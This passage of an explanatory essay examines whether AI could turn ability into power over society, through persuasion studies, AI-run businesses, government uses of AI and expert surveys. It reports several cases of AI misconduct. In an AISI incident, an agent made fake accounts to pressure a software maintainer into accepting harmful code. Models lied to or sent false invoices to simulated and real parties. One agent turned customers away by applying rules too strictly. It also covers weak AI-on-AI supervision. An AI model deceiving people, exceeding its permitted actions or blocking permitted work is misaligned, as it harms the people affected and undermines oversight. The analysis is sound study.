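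In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the model's puzzle results impressive. But he predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks and do better where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize says that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not call the model an AGI.

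Training probably explains much of this unevenness. A developer can let a model attempt a proof or a puzzle millions of times and reward each success automatically, but somebody has to read a research report to judge it. If so, AI will stay weakest where success is slow or expensive to judge. But developers have a strong incentive to find ways around this problem, and the rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that they are making progress.

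These results don't support the strongest reading of Chilson and Schwitzgebel either. AI's abilities are uneven, but many still improve together. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models at mathematics, puzzles, programming, hacking and using ordinary computer software.

### Which abilities matter for power

"Smarter than us" could mean that an AI does better on average, but the average depends on what we choose to count. It could also mean that the AI does better at nearly everything, which would make it a superintelligence. Epoch AI's results show that, as of December 2026, the leading public models have not reached that level. For the question of who controls society, the most useful meaning is the narrower one that an AI is better than us at whatever decides a struggle for power.

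Skill at hacking might affect who holds power in a way that solving the Riemann hypothesis would not, because hacking can provide money, secrets and control of machines without anyone's consent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests this skill. The Remote Labor Index, which tests paid remote work, is also more relevant to power than any mathematics test because such work earns money, even though an AI's wages normally go to its owner.

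Most lasting power also requires people to cooperate. Someone who wants it has to judge whom to trust, hold an alliance together, and notice when a plan is failing and abandon it. No benchmark tests these skills well, because there is seldom an agreed right answer. The faults that Epoch AI found, such as sticking with a first attempt and overrating one's own work, would be serious in a political leader, although many leaders have had them.

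How much such faults protect people depends on whether an AI needs every ability at once. Suppose a plan has five stages, and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing each of the four technical stages but only a 20 per cent chance of completing the fifth, a negotiation. The plan works about 19 per cent of the time (0.99⁴ × 0.2), and further progress on the technical stages could raise this only to 20 per cent. But if the AI can pay or persuade someone who negotiates successfully 80 per cent of the time to handle the negotiation, the plan works about 77 per cent of the time, although the AI is no better at negotiating.

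## Experiments on turning ability into influence

An AI that negotiates badly can still carry out its plans if it can persuade people to help or earn enough money to hire them. Researchers have tested AI systems on both. Chess players have tested the more general question of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources.

### Changing political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group who had no such conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025, one of the two most persuasive models, moved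 people's ratings by almost 12 points on average. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models persuaded only slightly better than small ones, which suggests that influence doesn't come mainly from general ability. Across all models, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only 1.6 extra points of persuasion. At that rate, ten extra points would take about two million times as much computing power. The later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this stage were 3.5 points apart, and the better one also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

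Training specifically for persuasion helped small models most. At each turn, a small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the effect of an older version of GPT-4o. These results support Patel's view that getting better at other tasks does not bring much influence. They are not very reassuring, though, because people who can't afford a large model can still have a persuasive one.

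The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. A model told to present facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI about the leading candidates in recent elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points out of 100. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that video adverts usually have smaller effects. About a third of the change remained more than a month later. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade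 them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might be different in a real campaign.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used almost 19,000 conversations to test whether AI persuades better than skilled people. Nobody told the participants whether they were messaging a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm also took part, and most had held thousands of such conversations. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points out of 100.

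| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

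The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

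Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These experiments don't quite test that, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The closest test is an experiment on charitable giving, in which each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. But donating part of £1 to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations also led people to sign real petitions, but this too requires very little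 sacrifice.

The result with the slowed-down AI partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The best people did just as well as the AI at the same pace, as we would expect if human persuaders were already close to the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that extreme speed seldom matters, and in these conversations speed accounted for the AI's whole lead.

They made a similar prediction about forecasting elections and other events. In October 2025, the best human forecasters still outperformed the best language model on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute projected that the models would catch up around November 2026, so this prediction may not hold for much longer.

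Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. If an AI talked once to a tenth of a country's voters and moved each of them by a lasting 1.9 points, average opinion would change by only 0.19 points. Regular conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test them.

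The participants were also paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes exchanging messages with a stranger. People may be harder to persuade when they are busy, and a friend or doctor they trust might do better than either the AI or the debaters did. An AI that had advised someone well for years might be trusted in the same way.

In all these experiments, the AI argued for the positions the researchers chose. Persuasive AI would therefore give power first to the people who instruct it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build AI models could gain even more, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

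### Chess with missing pieces

An AI with no money, allies or machines of its own has to make up for this with skill. Similarly, a strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. Players usually value a knight at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

Leela is a chess program with versions trained to play at odds, meaning without some of its pieces. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, people and other programs have played more than a million games against these versions, most of them with Leela missing its queen. One opponent was Hikaru Nakamura, among the best human players in the world at fast chess. Kaufman gives the results of three matches between them in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela won 14–2 without a knight and 9.5–4.5 without a rook, although Nakamura had the first move in eight of the 14 rook games. The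 match without a queen, played in an even faster form of the game, was a draw.

By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to a lead for Leela of about 340 rating points when it played without a knight, 130 without a rook and none without a queen. The figures are rough because the matches were short, the speeds differed and Leela had better hardware in the match without a rook. Even so, they show that a large advantage in skill can make up for a missing piece that would normally decide a game between two good players, but only up to a limit.

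Without its queen, Leela can win only if its opponent makes serious mistakes, so its designers trained it to play for positions in which people are likely to go wrong. Programs designed on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply are much worse at this. Stockfish is far stronger than any human in an ordinary game, but one strong amateur beat it at the first attempt when it started without a rook. Making up for a missing piece therefore takes a specialised skill at exploiting human errors, which general strength at chess does not guarantee.

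Leela also needs enough pieces to create complications. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* needed about nine games to beat it when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter argues that looking far ahead helps a program most when it has many possible moves. With only a few pieces left, Leela had so few moves that a careful person could check that each was harmless. More time also helps people check moves, and strong players with enough time can beat Leela when it has no queen.

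An AI that tried to gain power starting with nothing would be in a worse position than Leela. It would be more like a chess player with only a king, who cannot give checkmate however well they play. Its opponents also would not have to take turns with it, and could cut off its electricity. But unlike a chess player, the AI could try to acquire more resources and persuade its opponents' supporters to change sides, and money would help with both.

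### Running a business

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its AI, Claude, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The AI lost money at first. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI to run a shop.

By December 2025, newer models, better software tools and stricter procedures had largely eliminated the shop's loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making the AI check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Grace's argument that people owe much of their success to shared methods seems to apply to AI too, since an ordinary office routine helped here.

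Anthropic also appointed a second AI as the shop's chief executive, to keep the first one under control. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to both AIs running on the same underlying model and sharing many of the same blind spots. This is small but direct evidence that rulers could have trouble using one AI to supervise another. The AIs were also still easy to fool. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

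AI does much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $820 a month.

Several models lied to the simulated suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged prices about a fifth lower than it had really paid. It finished with $9,235. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and made the most money, so a model did not have to be dishonest to succeed.

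Success in the simulation has not yet carried over to real markets. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three leading models thought up and ran 15 businesses with real money, and all 15 made a loss. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and that no human was allowed to help. The table gives the results for each model's five businesses.

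| | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and reports for building permits, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business.

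The test lasted just over three days, and most human founders would not make a profit in that time either. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. All 12 sales came from paid adverts, which suggests why real markets are harder than Vending-Bench. The simulation supplies customers to any machine with suitable goods and prices, but a new business has to get strangers to notice and trust it.

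Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which ruthless tactics failed to make money. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Almost every model also chose to spend most of its time inactive.

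An AI that already has money can hire people, as Lee's reader suggested. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and ordered too much stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that five months later the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna could hire people only because its owners had paid for everything in advance, and it would need to make a profit to keep its staff without the owners' help.

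### An AI that deceived people without instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in ten of 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI found. In the most serious case, the model tried to add harmful code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

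The agent was trying to complete the exercise, and influence over a stranger was a means to that end. It had no apparent interest in power for its own sake. The argument for instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, though here it appeared on a small scale.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some of the models' safety filters off, which ordinary users cannot do. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without those mistakes. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

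In the persuasion experiments, AI could beat world-champion debaters at changing the minds of volunteers who had little at stake. Here it failed with someone who was responsible for the software, had reason to be suspicious and could say no. Many people who guard money, weapons or computer systems are in a similar position.

But an AI can make many attempts. Suppose each guardian has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. An AI that approached 50 of them would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one to agree. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

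### Short tests and lasting power

A single success gives an AI little lasting power if people can undo it. AISI stopped the exercise and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, and later began to introduce monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. Anthropic's staff took back control of the shop from Mihir. To keep its influence over a government or a company, an AI would have to succeed again after people had found out what it was doing and changed the rules, which none of these tests required.

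The tests could also underestimate AI. Most of them end after a few minutes or days, and the AI then loses any money, contacts and reputation it has gained. The mayors of the palace took several generations to go from running the royal household to being kings, and a three-day test of any one of them would have shown only that he was a competent manager. An AI that kept its gains could start each attempt from a stronger position.

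All the organisations that ran these tests could end them with almost no disruption, since nobody depended on a vending machine or a debating partner. A system that pays pensions or runs a power grid can seldom be shut down so easily.

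## What governments, armies and firms have handed to AI so far

Governments have begun to give AI systems official positions, so people can now compare the claim that rulers would never hand power to a machine with what rulers do. A job title is weak evidence because it may come with no authority. Which decisions the AI makes and who can overrule it matter more. The table gives all three for four systems.

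| | Title | What the AI does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Minister | Helps people use online services; will supervise bids for government contracts | Officials and the prime minister |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | Voting member of a state fund's board | Analyses documents and prepares recommendations | The other board members and the government |
| National AI System (United Arab Emirates) | Advisory member of the cabinet and federal boards | Analyses decisions and gives advice | Ministers and board members |
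| Lavender (Israel) | None | Reportedly rates how likely people are to be militants | The officers who approve each strike |

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Diella started in January 2025 as a government chatbot. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it to parliament as the world's first AI minister and promised that it would rid public tenders of corruption. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

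Diella's title took no power from Rama. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. His subordinates are the ones who stand to lose power. In remarks published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that officials would no longer be able to manipulate a company's documents, because Diella would collect the data itself from more than 40 public registries. The objection that rulers guard their power does not account for rulers who distrust their officials. Such a ruler may give the officials' work to an AI to gain control, much as al-Salih Ayyub bought mamluks because he distrusted his free soldiers.

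This only works if the ruler can trust whoever builds and runs the AI. Diella's developer is the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI). Prosecutors accuse its director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Both were under house arrest, Tirana Times reported. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group.

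As of mid-August, prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone, and IntelliNews notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella. But someone who secretly changed Diella's instructions could rig every tender, whereas a corrupt official can rig only the ones they handle. Davidson and colleagues describe the same danger when they warn of secret loyalties in military AI. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that Rama has promised Diella will be fully auditable and traceable at every step. That would help less if the auditors relied on the agency, because they could miss what it wanted to hide.

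Diella does not yet run any tenders. In October 2025 Rama set 2026 as the target for an AI procurement system, according to Periskopi's *Rama* (2025). On 10 November 2026, at a forum in Paris, he still described running procurement entirely with AI as an aim (24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*). A week later, in Tirana, he presented a new procurement model and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. With six weeks of the year left, the government could no longer meet the original target. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

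The government's summary of that presentation, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, promises that technology will support every step of the process but humans will still make the decisions. Both this and what Rama had said in Paris could turn out to be true, though they sound like opposites. In the same speech, Rama said that Diella would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, which largely determine who wins. If the specification for a thousand laptops includes a feature that only one supplier offers, the official who signs the contract will have only one bid to choose from. The official could refuse to sign, but would need to know a lot about laptops to see why they should.

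Albania appears to have made some progress without needing an AI minister. Contracts negotiated directly, without a competition, fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, according to Rama's figures. However, AKSHI's officials allegedly rigged formally open tenders, which this measure would not detect.

### A vote on the board of a state fund

In September 2025 Kazakhstan's government elected an AI called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company, as its only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna controls the national railway, the electricity grid operator and many of the country's largest oil, gas and uranium companies. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026).

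SKAI formally has more authority than Diella. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls it an independent member with voting rights, and the fund's chief executive at the time, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". SKAI can draw on every board decision since 2008. It took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report. But the report describes a more modest use of AI by the board, to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations.

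It is also unclear whether SKAI can legally be a director. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) notes that under Kazakh company law only a natural person (a human being) can sit on a board. The fund told a shareholders' association that a special law lets the government elect its board members. Unicase answers that this law determines who chooses the members but doesn't settle who is eligible.

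SKAI also needs people to upload its documents and sign its ballots, which matters because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Unicase Law Firm advises investors to consider asking for a written promise of compensation if someone successfully challenges a decision SKAI took part in.

One vote among eight can change the result only when the others are almost evenly divided. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news agency Fergana that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. If he is right, whoever writes the prompts may in effect have an extra vote.

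Events in late 2026 showed that the state controls the fund. On 11 November the security service detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December Tokayev appointed a new chief executive, called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and gave the government a month to propose reforms. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI as a member in August, but the new management could remove it.

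The fund's plans for its ordinary offices may matter more than the seat on the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial intelligence as a strategic tool* reports that more than 35 AI agents already work in areas such as finance, procurement and legal support. The fund wants to extend them to the companies it owns and make up to 70 per cent of decisions "with AI support" within two years. This could mean anything from a quick summary to a recommendation that a manager only has to approve, so the target alone does not show how much authority people would give up.

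### Advice and draft laws in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has given AI a role in more parts of government than either of the other two states has, though with a less senior title. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies as an advisory member from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). The system took up its role on federal boards in January 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

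The UAE's AI system advises without a vote, which fits the prediction that rulers would keep power. The sheikhs who lead the country do not have to win a national election, and they can ignore or remove the system as they please. Its advice may still be good enough that they stop overruling it, and official titles would not show whether this had happened.

In April 2025 the UAE said it would use AI to help write its laws. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to regularly suggest updates to them, and the government hoped to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* points out that other countries already use AI to write legislation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UAE's white paper prioritises clarity and coherence over speed and calls for human oversight.

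These principles may be hard to follow while meeting the target. Suppose a law that used to take 100 days, with 60 for drafting and 40 for review, must now take 30. Even if AI cut the drafting time to nothing, officials would have to finish their review in 30 days instead of 40.

In 2026 the UAE went beyond using AI for advice and drafting and set a target of using AI agents in half of all government sectors and operations within two years. In April it renamed a ministerial council the AI and Development Council and told it to supervise the expansion (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*). In May the cabinet approved a list of federal services for the first phase (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The rulers themselves chose to delegate their civil servants' work to AI, while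 keeping their own.

### A target list in Gaza

The best-known military case comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. The officers said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. They said staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

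One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, people could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. If the system was wrong about one name in ten, roughly 3,700 of those people were not militants, and a check of their sex would have caught few of the mistakes. (The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate in the sample may not apply to all of it.)

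The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't establish how careful the checks were, because the officers spoke anonymously and the army's records are secret. In both accounts people approved the targets, but the accounts differ enormously on how much checking those people did.

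If the officers' account is accurate, the generals kept all their authority. They chose the score above which someone became a target, and they could lower it when they wanted more targets. But they handed over the judgement about each individual. The officers described much the same habit as Aguirre's imagined commander, who ends up clicking "yes, go ahead", but with a system they believed was wrong one time in ten. The habit apparently owed more to the pressure of war than to any great intelligence in the machine.

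### Promises of human control

Several leaders have recently promised that people will stay in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The compact is still a proposal and binds nobody, including Britain. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

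President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this. So neither state has accepted a duty the other could hold it to. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that promise in writing, but not in a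 treaty.

Companies have made similar promises. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by getting around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version should guide development from 2027. Microsoft can change the code, but it is more specific than the leaders' statements, because somebody could test whether a model accepts shutdown.

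None of these pledges is legally binding. The Kazakh rule that directors must be human is binding, but if Unicase reads it correctly, the government broke it by appointing SKAI. A law on human control protects people only if somebody is willing to enforce it against the state.

The promise that Bessent described is also loosely worded. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is "involved" in the decision, so an army could keep the promise while letting a machine choose nearly all its targets. A stricter pledge would have to cover how much time the person has, what information they see, and whether they can refuse without being punished.

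### Agents for everyone

Much of the delegation to AI happens outside governments and armies. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, without waiting to be asked. Meta offers a rival agent, Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

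Each user gives an agent very little power and can take it back by disconnecting an account, but the total could be large. If 10 million people each let an agent spend $20 a week, the agents would direct $10.4 billion a year. Many users probably allow much less, since the 10 million figure counts everyone who set up an account, whether or not they connected a bank card. But an agent that someone uses every day learns who their friends are, what they earn and when they give in, and it may gain the trust that the AI in the persuasion experiments lacked.

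A company's agents also run on nearly the same model. If that model came to slightly favour one shop, news site or political party, it would affect millions of people at once, and few would notice the bias in their own purchases or email. The company is the most likely source of such a bias, as the persuasion researchers also warned, but a fault in training could produce one that nobody chose.

The companies that build AI have delegated even more of their own work. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Their managers chose this, but they did so one task at a time, for speed, while competitors were doing the same.

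As AI writes more of a company's code, the company would also lose more by switching the AI off. If AI writes three-quarters of the code and the staff can't write any faster than they do now, switching it off would cut the company's output to a quarter. If AI writes nine-tenths, output would fall to a tenth. Engineers who mostly review code may also get worse at writing it. AI companies also use software to test and monitor their next models. If AI writes that software too, the people responsible for safety depend on the kind of system they are meant to check.

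### How much control is left

In all four official cases, people have kept formal power. Rama can change Diella's job, the Kazakh government can remove SKAI, the UAE's ministers can ignore their adviser, and Israeli commanders decide how to use Lavender. The objection that rulers would keep power predicts this, and it counts against the idea that leaders will casually give a machine their authority.

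But it has not been a severe test, because the best public models still fall short of good human professionals at open-ended work, and a ruler therefore loses little by keeping the important decisions. A ruler would have much more to lose if keeping them meant losing a war or falling far behind a rival. Of these cases, only Lavender involved that kind of pressure, and the officers said that the army approved the use of its lists about two weeks into the war.

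On the other reading, control depends less on who signs a decision than on who does the work that leads to it. Under the Frankish kings, for example, the mayors of the palace held power that a list of kings would not show. AI is now taking on such work in tenders, draft laws, target lists and code. This resembles the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but so far it also resembles the spread of any useful tool. People depend on accountants and satellite navigation without losing control of their lives. Most of the figures are also targets or counts of users. The UAE's 50 per cent and Samruk-Kazyna's 70 per cent are targets, and Albania has already missed one of its own.

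Even a record of how often people overrule AI would be hard to interpret. Suppose officials approve 98 per cent of a system's recommendations and reject only bad ones. The system might be right 98 per cent of the time, with officials catching every mistake, or right 90 per cent of the time, with officials catching only a fifth of its mistakes. The approval rate is the same, but in the second case 8 per cent of all recommendations are wrong but still approved.

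Airports tell such cases apart with X-ray machines that occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. Supervisors then count how many of these pictures the screeners find. Albania could do the same by adding rigged evaluations to the ones that Diella sends to officials. The method would work less well for a cabinet, because ministers often disagree about which advice is bad.

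## What experts and the public expect

How dangerous officials think an AI is partly determines how much they let it decide and how closely they check it. Surveys of AI researchers, forecasters and the public can show where informed people disagree and why, but not who is right, because nobody has a track record of predicting what a superintelligence would do.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

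*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind. Invitations went out in October 2023 to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, replied. The basic question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, got one of two variants instead. The table gives the answers in per cent.

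| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the basic question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Researchers therefore disagree widely, even though the median is 5 per cent.

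The medians also break a rule of probability. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine. All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so someone who answered 10 per cent might have been thinking of everyone dying, or of people living comfortably without any influence.

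Respondents to the survey also judged how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance, so many researchers doubted the premise that AI would seek power. But 73 per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and in that scenario the rulers keep their power and use AI to extend it.

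Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. In aggregate, the researchers they surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. They also expected AI to take 27 years to become able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey. People who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated the danger, but a proof about fluids is little evidence of whether governments could restrain an AI.

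Small changes in wording can greatly change such estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5 per cent. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Those respondents were college graduates, and the effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

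### Newer surveys

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the figures don't measure exactly how far opinion has moved.

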